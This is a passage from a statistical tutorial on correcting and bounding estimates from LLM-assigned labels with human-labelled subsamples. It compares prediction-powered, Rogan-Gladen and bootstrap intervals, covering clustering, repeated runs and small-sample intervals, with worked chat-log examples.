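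The difference p − pₛ is positive when the random draw includes too few of the logs that the LLM flags, and negative when it includes too many. In the running example it is zero, because the subsample matches the corpus exactly, so every λ gives 10%. A real subsample would not match exactly. Suppose that people flag 94 of the 1,000 logs in the subsample, and that the LLM flags 76 of those and 40 others. The LLM then flags 11.6% of the subsample but 12.5% of the corpus. The draw contains too few LLM-flagged logs, and so probably too few human positives, which means the estimate should be somewhat above 9.4%. The choice of λ determines how far to raise it for that gap of 0.9 points.

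The Rogan-Gladen formula is the same estimator with λ = 1/J when J and Sp come from the same subsample as h. The LLM's share in that subsample, pₛ, then equals J × h + (1 − Sp) exactly, and substituting this into the formula gives h + (p − pₛ)/J.

| Method | λ | Estimate from the mismatched subsample | 95% half-width in the running example | Human labels needed for that precision without an LLM |
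|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 9.4% | 1.9 points | 1,000 |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.62 | 10.0% | 1.4 points | about 1,850 |
| Plain prediction-powered | 1 | 10.3% | 1.6 points | about 1,370 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.33 | 10.6% | 2.0 points | about 850 |

The weights in the table are from the running example. The third column instead uses the weights estimated from the mismatched subsample, which are 0.63 for the tuned weight and 1.31 for Rogan-Gladen.

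The best weight is the slope from a regression of the human labels on the LLM labels, Cov(human, LLM)/Var(LLM). In the example, the covariance is 0.08 − 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.0675 and the variance is 0.109, which gives 0.62. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels, this slope is the difference between two shares that the researcher already has. People flagged 64% of the logs that the LLM flagged and 2.3% of the others, a difference of about 62 percentage points. Each additional LLM flag in the corpus therefore raises the estimated number of human flags by 0.62, and the tuned estimate equals the stratified estimate from the same subsample.

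Angelopoulos and colleagues compute p from only the items without human labels and divide the slope by 1 + n/N to compensate. For the chat logs, that gives a λ of 0.61 and leaves the corrected share unchanged.

### Why a correction can be worse than ignoring the LLM

When the corpus is much larger than the subsample, the variance of the estimate is close to

[σ²(human) − 2λ Cov(human, LLM) + λ² σ²(LLM)]/n.

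As λ rises from zero, the variance falls at first, because the LLM labels account for part of the chance difference between the subsample and the corpus. The variance is lowest at the best weight, 0.62. Beyond that, the estimator overcorrects for the difference, and at twice the best weight, about 1.23, the variance returns to its value at zero. The plain estimator, at 1, is inside that range. Rogan-Gladen, at 1.33, is just outside it and so has slightly higher variance than human labels alone.

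The plain estimator therefore helps only if the best weight is above one half. Rogan-Gladen helps only if the squared correlation between the human and LLM labels is above one half, and in the example that squared correlation is 0.46. In the next table, the human share stays at 10% and the subsample at 1,000 logs, while the quality of the LLM varies. The last four columns give 95% half-widths in percentage points.

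| Sensitivity, specificity | J | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Plain | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.80, 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 15.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

With a very good LLM, the choice of correction hardly matters. In the third row, five more false alarms per hundred negatives make the plain estimator worse than using no LLM. In the last row, the labels carry almost no information, so the tuned estimator gives them a weight of only 0.07, but Rogan-Gladen gives them a weight of 5.

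Chen and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, the tuned estimator is the most precise, followed by the plain estimator and then Rogan-Gladen. The tuned estimator is as precise as any method can be with these data without further assumptions. The best weight is never above 1, which is the plain estimator's weight, and Rogan-Gladen's weight of 1/J is never below 1, so Rogan-Gladen overshoots the best weight at least as far as the plain estimator does.

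In the paper's simulations with 2,000 items and up to 200 human labels, the tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain ones. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

They found the same ranking on Chatbot Arena, where they treated human votes as the truth for three pairs of models and used a tenth of the votes for the correction. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% tuned intervals had close to 90% coverage and an average width of 27 to 30 points. The plain intervals were 35 to 44 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide and ruled out very little. Even the tuned correction probably didn't help here. Each pair had only 41 to 49 votes for the correction, but the usual formula gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide from those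 votes alone. The two LLM judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46, so their labels added little information.

Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan-Gladen gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming unlimited LLM labels. If the LLM's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% when the true share is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any true share, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

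Correcting the LLM's total can give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* describes a job recommendation project in which an LLM classified about 4,000 records and people checked about 100. Sensitivity was 73.5% and specificity 77.8%. The Rogan-Gladen formula raised the estimated share of positives from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%, or a margin of about 19 points. The correction removed a real bias in the LLM's figure, but if the checked records were a random sample, their human labels alone would have given a margin of about 9 or 10 points.

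The plain estimator has also had larger errors than human labels alone on real text. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used three LLMs to label hate speech in online comments and types of protest in event reports, and then estimated regression coefficients. With 300 human-labelled comments, the typical error was 5.23 percentage points for human labels alone and 5.67 to 6.25 for the plain estimator, depending on the LLM. With 450 human-labelled protest reports, it was 5.19 for human labels alone and 5.21 to 5.40 for the plain estimator.

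One change to the plain correction is to ask the LLM for a probability for each category and use those probabilities in place of its single chosen label. This cut the error by 3% to 21% across three datasets. Another is to use the human labels to learn how to predict a human label from the LLM's output, which serves a similar purpose to tuning λ. This did better than human labels alone for every dataset and LLM.

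### How far tuning can be trusted

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the tuned estimator is at least as precise as both human labels alone and the plain correction. In their simulations with 10,000 predictions, it behaved like the plain correction when the predictions were accurate and like human labels alone when they were poor. It was more precise than both when the predictions were moderately accurate.

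The researcher has to estimate λ from the same human labels, which adds some error. For the chat logs, λ has a standard error of about 0.04. Even an error of 0.08 in λ widens the true margin by less than 1%, because the variance is nearly flat around its minimum. With 100 human labels, of which only about ten would be positive, λ is much more uncertain and the large-sample result is less reliable.

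A low J is a reason for caution with any correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with an interval before relying on any corrected figure. For the chat logs, that interval runs from 0.67 to 0.83, well above zero, so the labels are clearly informative. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral Large graded a smaller model's answers to biology questions, and J was 0.09 with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the labels may not have been informative. Rogan-Gladen would then divide by a number that might be zero or negative. The tuned estimator degrades more gradually as J falls because its weight shrinks along with J.

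### When the share changes between the subsample and the corpus

All these comparisons assume that the human-labelled logs are a random sample of the corpus. Researchers sometimes reuse human labels from an earlier project, and if the category was rarer or more common then, the ranking reverses.

Suppose people coded 1,000 logs in spring, with the same results as in the running example, and the researcher now has a winter corpus in which people would flag 20% of the logs. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the LLM flags 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 20% of the winter logs. The raw share is right because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. The first column of figures shows each method's result for this corpus.

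| Method | Same error rates in winter | Specificity falls to 0.90 in winter |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Human labels from spring alone | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Plain prediction-powered | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20.0% | 25.3% |

Only the Rogan-Gladen estimator is designed to recover the right answer from the raw share. The plain estimator subtracts the 2.5 points of excess flags measured in spring, though there is no excess in winter. The tuned estimator discounts most of the rise in flags as if it were sampling noise. Its interval of plus or minus 1.4 points, computed as usual, would not come near 20%.

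Lee and colleagues state that for Rogan-Gladen to remain valid under such a change, the LLM's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in the corpus as in the human-labelled set. This means that among items with the same human label, the LLM must be as likely to give each label in the corpus as in the human-labelled set. In their simulation, the true share was 50% in the corpus and varied from 25% to 75% in the human-labelled set. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but the plain prediction-powered estimator did not.

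The original paper on prediction-powered inference also has a version for this situation. It estimates how often the model assigns each label to items of each true category, then inverts the table of these rates, called a confusion matrix. With two categories, this gives the Rogan-Gladen formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to count plankton in underwater images from 2014, using error rates from 2013 images, after the proportion of plankton had changed. Their interval contained the true count, unlike the interval computed by treating the model's labels as correct.

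The condition can easily fail. In winter, more users might ask for help with messages about doctors' appointments, which the LLM wrongly flags. If that lowers specificity to 0.90, Rogan-Gladen gives 25.3% instead of 20% (last column), and nothing in the LLM's labels would reveal the mistake. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long texts, then combining the corrected shares, which helps if the error rates are stable within each group. Reusing one set of error rates for all the models a judge grades carries the same risk.

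The tuned estimator depends on a different pair of rates, the shares of flagged and of unflagged logs that human coders marked positive. Deliberately coding extra flagged logs doesn't change these rates, but it distorts sensitivity and specificity, and the stratum weights are the right way to correct that distortion.

A fresh random subsample from the winter corpus makes both kinds of assumption unnecessary. Coding 200 winter logs and using the tuned estimator would give an interval of about plus or minus 3.7 points. That is wider than the interval the old labels appear to give, but it doesn't depend on the LLM making the same mistakes in both seasons.

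### The prediction-powered bootstrap

The formulas above cover shares and averages. Ratios, correlations and other figures would each need a new formula for the interval. The prediction-powered bootstrap, which Zrnic calls PPBoot, uses resampling instead of these formulas. For the plain estimator on the chat logs, it works as follows.

1. Separate the 1,000 logs that have both labels from the 99,000 that have only an LLM label.
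2. Draw 1,000 logs with replacement from the human-labelled logs. Keep the human label and the LLM label of each log together.
3. Draw 99,000 labels with replacement from the other logs.
4. Compute the corrected share: the LLM's share in the second draw, plus the human share in the first draw, minus the LLM's share in the first draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times.
6. Sort the corrected shares. The middle 95% of them form the 95% interval.

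One pass might draw 74 logs that both the human and the LLM flagged, 49 false alarms, 22 misses and 855 logs that neither flagged. The human's share is then 9.6% and the LLM's share is 12.3%. If the LLM's share in the other draw is 12.6%, the corrected share is 12.6 + 9.6 − 12.3 = 9.9%. Over many passes, the middle 95% of corrected shares run from about 8.4% to 11.6%, consistent with the formula's margin of 1.6 points.

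Keeping the two labels together in step 2 is essential. The correction is precise because the human and LLM shares tend to rise and fall together from one draw to the next, so much of the variation cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. If it resampled the two columns of labels separately, the shares would vary independently, and the margin would be 2.8 points instead of 1.6.

For the tuned version, the researcher first runs a bootstrap to estimate the weight λ, recording three figures in each pass: the human share among the human-labelled logs, the LLM's share among the same logs, and the LLM's share among the other logs. λ is the covariance of the first two figures divided by the sum of the variances of the two LLM shares, which is about 0.61 here. The researcher then runs the bootstrap again, multiplying both LLM shares in step 4 by λ. The pass described above would give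 9.6 + 0.61 × (12.6 − 12.3) = 9.8%.

The same two draws work for Rogan-Gladen, as Fiedler shows by resampling human-labelled and other items separately for every estimator. Step 4 then recomputes sensitivity and specificity from the first draw and the raw share from the second. If J is close to zero, it may be positive in some passes and negative in others, and the corrected shares vary widely. Drawing more resamples does not fix this.

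Zrnic tested PPBoot on datasets in which every item already had a true label. In each test, Zrnic split the data at random 100 times, hid all but a small part of the true labels, and computed 90% intervals from 1,000 resamples. The intervals were meant to cover the figure computed from all the true labels. For the share of spiral galaxies, PPBoot and the formula gave intervals of practically the same width. For an odds ratio in a study of proteins, PPBoot's intervals were slightly wider than the formula's. For the median activity of a gene, they were considerably narrower and still had correct coverage.

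Coverage fell slightly below 90% in one test, on the relationship between income and health insurance. Zrnic suggests that more resamples might fix this, though the shortfall may also be due to chance. With 100 splits, the observed coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so these tests can detect only large shortfalls.

Treating the predictions as data gave zero coverage for the correlation between income and health insurance, as it did for the correlation between age and income described earlier.

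PPBoot also assumes that the human labels were not used to produce the LLM labels. For researchers who want to train a model on the human-labelled items, Zrnic provides a version that divides these items into, for example, ten parts and trains ten models, each on nine parts. Each model then labels the part it was not trained on, so that the measured errors are not too small. For the rest of the corpus, the method uses the average of the ten models' predictions.

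### Holding the corpus fixed

Step 3 is correct when the target is the human share in a wider population. If the target is that share in this corpus alone, the LLM's share is known exactly and should stay the same in every pass.

The researcher can then skip step 3, use the LLM's share for the whole corpus, 12.5%, in every pass, and resample only the human-labelled logs. The resulting standard error has to be multiplied by the finite-population correction, √(1 − n/N), where N is now the size of the whole corpus. With 1,000 human-labelled logs out of 100,000, these changes only reduce the plain estimator's margin from 1.59 to 1.57 points.

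In a smaller corpus, it matters whether the margin is for the corpus or the wider population. If people had coded 1,000 of 5,000 logs, with the same shares and error rates, the tuned estimator would have a margin of 1.5 points for the wider population and 1.2 points for the corpus. The population margin is larger because the 5,000 logs are themselves a fairly small sample of all conversations.

Wang and Li make this distinction. They treat each of their three text collections, which contain between about 3,000 and 4,300 items, as fixed, so their intervals cover only the uncertainty from showing the method only some of the human labels. In their simulations, where the target is a coefficient in a wider population, they also include the variation between generated datasets.

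A researcher who has not settled on a target is safer with all the steps of PPBoot, which give the wider interval.

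## Choosing the unit to resample and the type of interval

The prediction-powered bootstrap draws one chat log at a time, which gives the right spread only if the logs vary independently. The resampled unit must be whatever varies independently, and all the data belonging to it must be drawn together. If five labels come from five runs on one log, the unit is the log. If a researcher picked users at random and took all their logs, the unit is the user.

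Hesterberg's general rule is to draw resamples the way the researcher drew the data, while holding known quantities fixed. A researcher who coded 315 flagged and 685 unflagged logs therefore draws 315 from the flagged logs and 685 from the unflagged logs in every resample.

### Three bootstraps on ten labels

In the earlier list of ten labels, the LLM flagged three logs, and the bootstrap standard error of the share was 0.145. Suppose five users each wrote two of these logs, so each user's logs form a cluster. The LLM flagged both of user A's logs, one of user B's, and none from users C, D and E.

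- The row-level bootstrap draws ten logs with replacement and ignores who wrote them. The standard error is 0.145, as before.
- The cluster bootstrap draws five users with replacement and keeps both logs of each one. Drawing A, C, C, B and E gives three flags out of ten, and drawing A, A, B, D and E gives five. The standard error is 0.179.
- The hierarchical bootstrap also draws five users, but then draws two logs with replacement from each user's own logs. This extra step only matters for user B, who can now contribute two flags, one or none. The standard error is 0.192.

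The cluster bootstrap gives a larger standard error than the row-level one because user A's two flags always enter or leave a resample together.

### What clustering costs

If each cluster has m labels and the intraclass correlation (here the share of variance between clusters) is ρ, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent labels by a factor called the design effect:

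design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The standard error grows by the square root of this factor. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, as in the earlier calculation for repeated ratings. (Kish's formula for weighted samples, used earlier, measures the effect of unequal weights instead.)

In the earlier case, 5,000 users wrote 20 logs each. If ρ is 0.1 for the human labels, a researcher who draws 50 users and has people code all their logs gets 1,000 labels with a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. These labels estimate the human share only as precisely as about 345 independent labels would, so the margin around it rises from 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points.

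A simple random sample of 1,000 logs avoids this problem because it would include about 900 users, so few logs would share an author. If the target is the share in this corpus, the row-level interval needs no adjustment. Anglin (2026) confirmed this by simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*. Intervals that ignored authorship covered the true value about 95% of the time when texts were drawn at random from the whole population.

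The effect of clustering on the standard error varies widely between datasets. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for clusters, using Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The adjustment made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

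Accounting for clustering can widen the intervals without changing the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four LLMs by comparing their research proposals in pairs. It has 1,200 pairs in 200 groups, each with six pairs drawn from the same four proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of individual pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

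### Several runs on each item

In July 2026 the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of an LLM that sorts items into four categories and is right 70% of the time. Each of the 2,000 trials had 200 items and 5,000 resamples, and the quantity to estimate was the accuracy of a single run. The table shows the results with five runs per item, except for the first row, which uses one run per item.

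| Bootstrap | Labels for each item drawn | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-level | Its only label | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster | All five | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical | Five drawn with replacement from its five | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Single-draw | One picked at random from its five | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Majority vote | The most common of its five | 0% | 8.9 points |

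The majority-vote version fails because its interval centres on the accuracy of the vote rather than that of a single run. If a single run is right 70% of the time on every item and there are only two categories, the majority of three runs is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. But a researcher who defines the LLM label as a majority vote wants the accuracy of the vote, and should resample the votes.

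The single-draw interval is too wide because the estimate averages 1,000 labels, while each resample has only 200. The hierarchical interval is too wide because it counts the randomness between runs almost twice. An item's average over five runs already contains some of that randomness, and redrawing the runs adds more. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the size of the excess. If σ²_B is the variance between items and σ²_W the variance between runs on the same item, the cluster bootstrap estimates the variance of an average over N items as

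(σ²_B + σ²_W/k)/N,

and the hierarchical bootstrap adds about (k − 1)/k × σ²_W/k inside the bracket. In Indeed's simulation ρ was 0.025, so with a total variance of 1 the bracket is 0.025 + 0.975/5 = 0.220. The extra term is 0.156, which makes the interval √(0.376/0.220) = 1.31 times as wide. The widths in the table have the same ratio.

The same variance formula shows how much k runs per item narrow the interval compared with one run:

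width factor = √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k).

With five runs and a ρ of 0.025, the factor is √(1.1/5) = 0.47, so the interval is less than half as wide as with one run. With a ρ of 0.9, the factor is √(4.6/5) = 0.96, so the four extra runs narrow the interval by only 4%. However many runs are added, the factor stays above √ρ, which is 0.16 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

The simulated ρ is unusually low because the LLM was equally likely to mislabel any item in a category. Zhou and colleagues measured ρ for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and for the median model, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. In the chat-log reruns, ρ was 0.89, so five runs would narrow the interval by less than 5%. At such values of ρ, the hierarchical interval is only about 1% wider than the cluster interval.

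The value of ρ also depends on which figure is being estimated. Indeed ran five models on the maths and biology questions of a benchmark, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and measured ρ for the difference in accuracy between the two prompts. It was 0.87 to 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B, whose differences were stable from run to run, and 0.00 to 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B, whose differences were tiny and mostly random. More runs can therefore help to estimate a difference between two prompts even when they hardly improve the estimate of the share from either prompt alone.

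Pooling the labels from all the runs and treating them as independent is wrong unless ρ is zero. Five runs on 1,000 chat logs give 5,000 labels, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. That is about half the correct figure for the LLM's share in a wider population (1.00 points) and about three times the correct figure for its average share in those 1,000 logs alone (0.15 points). Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on their programming problems, where the pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

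### Several texts by each author

Anglin studied texts grouped by author and found that the hierarchical bootstrap can be the better choice. The simulated population had 2,000 authors with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between authors, which gives a ρ of about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of authors from 5 to 50, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per author.

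With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, intervals from the regularized cluster bootstrap covered the true accuracy in 91.7% of samples, and those from the regularized hierarchical bootstrap did so in 94.7%. Both methods add one made-up author with one correct and one wrong label to the data before resampling. With about three texts per author, the cluster intervals had coverage close to 95%, and the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary.

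The number of clusters explains most of the difference from Indeed's results, because percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few independent units. Part of the shortfall is the factor of √((n − 1)/n) mentioned earlier. Hesterberg explains the rest: these intervals in effect use the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 standard errors, but the t distribution requires a larger one. For 20 authors the correct multiplier is 2.09, so the two effects together make the interval about 9% too narrow. For 200 items, the interval is 1% too narrow.

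The hierarchical bootstrap's double counting causes an error in the opposite direction. The formula of Zhou and colleagues gives the size of this error from ρ and the number of labels per cluster.

| Simulation | Clusters | Labels per cluster | ρ | Percentile interval too narrow by | Hierarchical step widens it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 200 items | 5 | 0.025 | 1% | 31% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99 problems | 5 | 0.76 | 2% | 2% |
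| Anglin, longer texts lists | 20 authors | about 30 | 0.11 | 9% | 10% |
| Anglin, shorter text lists | 20 authors | about 3 | 0.11 | 9% | 22% |

With 20 authors and 30 texts each, the two errors nearly cancel, but only by coincidence. With 200 texts per author, the hierarchical step would widen the interval by only 2%, leaving it too narrow. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, both errors are small, and both methods had coverage close to 95%.

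It is safer to correct for the small number of authors directly. For a proportion, Anglin adjusts the sample size in two steps and puts the result into an ordinary formula:

1. Divide the number of texts by the design effect. For 20 authors with 30 texts each, that is 600/(1 + 29 × 0.11), or about 143.
2. Multiply by the squared ratio of the normal to the t multiplier, (1.96/2.09)². This leaves about 126 texts.

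At an accuracy of 90%, the margin is then about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the researcher treats the 600 texts as independent. Intervals with both adjustments covered the true accuracy in 94.7% of Anglin's samples with 20 authors. Unadjusted intervals covered it about 65% of the time across the different numbers of authors.

For figures without a formula, Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval makes the same kind of correction by taking more extreme percentiles of the resampled figures. With 20 authors, a 95% interval runs from about the 1.6th to the 98.4th percentile instead of the 2.5th to the 97.5th.

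If the data have more than two levels, such as runs within logs within users, the researcher resamples users and keeps all their logs and runs.

### When there are very few clusters

No resampling method can measure the variation between clusters when the data contain only one or two. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of maths questions from templates by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems in every test, the cluster bootstrap had 97% coverage when the problems came from 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two software repositories. With a single repository it was zero, because every resample contained the same cluster.

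Qiu estimates ρ from other data. A pilot on 15 separate maths questions gave a ρ of 0.74. For ten templates with ten variants each, the square root of the design effect is √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 points by which scores actually varied. Intervals widened this way had 93% to 98% coverage for the accuracy of single answers. A researcher with chat logs from only four schools could use ρ from an earlier project with more schools, if the category and the students are similar.

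Some groups that look like clusters are better treated as strata. Qiu sorted the problems in another maths benchmark by subject and difficulty, and drew whole groups at random. The design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well, but that variation arose because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw. Fixing the mix removed it. If a researcher knows how common each type of log is in the corpus, stratifying by type is therefore better than treating the types as clusters.

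### When the subsample contains no errors

The type of interval matters most when a proportion is close to 0 or 1 and based on few labels, as is often the case with sensitivity. Suppose people assign only 20 of 1,000 logs to a rare category, and the LLM assigns all 20 to it too. Its estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the 95% intervals differ as follows.

| Interval | Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
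| Normal, or Wald | Estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors | 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | Middle 95% of resampled shares | 100% |
| BCa bootstrap | Percentiles adjusted for bias and skewness | Undefined |
| Wilson | All shares that are compatible with the data | 83.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | Exact binomial probabilities | 83.2% |
| Agresti-Coull | Normal interval after adding two hits and two misses | 80.6% |
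| Pseudo-count bootstrap | Percentile bootstrap after adding one hit and one miss | 86.4% |

If the LLM correctly labels all 20 positives in a sample, the normal interval for sensitivity has zero width because the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0. The percentile bootstrap interval also has zero width, since resampling 20 hits can only produce 20 hits. But if the true sensitivity is 95%, a sample of 20 positives contains no misses about 36% of the time. In Anglin's simulation of this case, both intervals had coverage of only 66%.

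The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value instead of from the estimate. It includes the candidates that are within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate. If the true sensitivity were 90%, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the observed 100% would be 1.5 standard errors away, so the interval includes 90%. If it were 80%, the observed value would be 2.2 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 80%.

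Adding made-up labels has a similar effect because it keeps the estimate from reaching 0 or 1. For the pseudo-count bootstrap, Anglin recommends adding one success and one failure. Adding two of each overcorrected in small samples, and coverage at a true value of 95% sometimes fell as low as 25%. Lee and colleagues use a similar adjustment for the error rates in their Rogan-Gladen interval.

The problem also affects the stratified estimate for rare categories. In the earlier example with a human share of 1%, people sometimes found no missed positives among the 833 unflagged logs they coded. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 833 has an upper limit of 0.46%. At that limit, about 450 of the roughly 98,000 unflagged logs in the corpus would be missed positives, which would add 0.45 percentage points to the total share.

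The type of interval hardly matters with more data and less extreme proportions. For the 100 positives among 1,000 chat logs, the normal interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9% and the Wilson interval from 8.3% to 12.0%.

### Intervals for F1, kappa and skewed figures

The Wilson and Agresti-Coull formulas only work for proportions, so they don't work for F1, a common summary of a classifier's performance. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that people also flag. In the running example, precision is 80/125 = 0.64 and sensitivity is 0.80, so F1 is 0.71. An interval for F1 has to reflect the uncertainty in both precision and sensitivity.

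For F1, the pseudo-count bootstrap adds one item to each of the four cells of the table that compares human and LLM labels. Anglin simulated a category that covered 10% of texts. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, while the pseudo-count version almost always reached about 95% or more.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval is another way to improve on the percentile interval. It shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. It estimates bias from the share of resampled figures that fall below the original estimate, and skewness by recomputing the figure with each item left out in turn. In Anglin's simulations, BCa was better than the plain percentile interval but still unreliable for proportions of 90% or more with fewer than about 50 labels.

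Indeed found no measurable benefit from BCa for accuracy. For Cohen's kappa, whose distribution is more skewed because it is a ratio, BCa raised coverage by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Indeed warns that BCa's two corrections are least reliable in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

For strongly skewed numbers, such as the length or cost of an LLM's answers, Hesterberg favours the bootstrap-t interval. For each resample, this method divides the difference between the resample's average and the original average by the resample's standard error. The percentiles of these ratios then replace the usual multiplier of 1.96. For an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, the bootstrap-t interval needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within 10% of its intended value. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about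 5,000.

### How many labels a chosen margin requires

Anglin calculated how many labels a 95% Agresti-Coull interval needs for a chosen margin. The numbers assume independent texts.

| True value | ±2.5 points | ±5 points | ±7.5 points | ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,288 | 320 | 140 | 78 |
| 80% | 983 | 245 | 108 | 61 |
| 90% | 562 | 145 | 69 | 40 |
| 95% | 314 | 93 | 48 | 31 |

For sensitivity, the sample size is the number of items that people labeled positive, not the number of all coded items. If people flag 10% of the chat logs and sensitivity is 80%, a margin of 5 points requires 245 positives, which means a simple random sample of about 2,450 logs. The subsample of 1,000 gives a margin of nearly 8 points. For precision, the sample size is the number of coded logs that the LLM flagged.

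If the texts come in clusters, the researcher multiplies these numbers by the design effect, and adds more if there are few clusters. It is usually better to sample more authors than more texts from each. With 400 texts, a ρ of 0.1 and a true value of 90%, Anglin's margin is 4.3 points for 40 authors with ten texts each, but 9.3 points for eight authors with 50 each.

### When a formula is enough

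Miller argues for formulas and calls bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". Miller relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, so its standard error is enough to construct the interval.

Miller also gives a formula for clusters:

1. Subtract the overall average from every score.
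2. Add up these differences within each cluster, and square each cluster's total.
3. Add the squares, take the square root, and divide by the number of scores.

For the five users with two logs each, the cluster totals are 1.4, 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Their squares sum to 3.2, so the standard error is √3.2/10 ≈ 0.179, the same as the cluster bootstrap gives.

Indeed agrees that the bootstrap is often unnecessary, but still prefers it for teams that want one method for everything. A new figure or a different number of runs may require a new formula, whereas the bootstrap requires only the code that computes the figure. The two methods gave practically the same results in Indeed's simulation. With 200 items and five runs, the formula had 94.7% coverage and the cluster bootstrap 95.2%, and their average interval widths differed by 0.02 percentage points.

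*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against both the normal interval and the bootstrap for small samples. It simulates tests with 3 to 100 questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval had only 92.5% coverage, and the bootstrap also fell short. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumed distribution of the true value and updates it with the data. When the questions came in clusters, only intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

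The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in the main simulations because the true accuracies came from the same distribution used as the prior for the intervals. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still had coverage at least as good as that of the normal intervals.

The Wilson formula is therefore enough for a plain share of independent items at any sample size. The variance formulas for the stratified and corrected shares are enough when the subsample contains a few dozen errors of each kind. The running example, with 45 false alarms and 20 misses, roughly meets this condition. The bootstrap is most useful for F1, kappa, medians and ratios, or as a check on a formula the researcher has programmed. But it can't reveal a wrong choice of unit, because on clustered data a row-level formula and a row-level bootstrap agree closely and both give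 intervals that are too narrow.

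## Using LLM labels in regressions and comparisons

Many studies relate labels to other variables as well as counting them. A researcher might ask whether older users request medical advice more often, or whether conversations with such requests last longer. Both questions call for a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more predictors. The label is the outcome in the first question and a predictor in the second, and the LLM's errors bias the two regressions in different ways.

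### When the label is the outcome

Suppose half of the 100,000 chat logs come from users aged 60 or over and the rest from younger users. Human coders would flag 10% of the logs in each group. The LLM catches 80% of the real requests in both groups, but older users more often want help with messages about doctors' appointments, which the LLM wrongly flags.

| | Under 60 | 60 or over | Difference |
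|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| LLM's specificity | 0.98 | 0.92 | |
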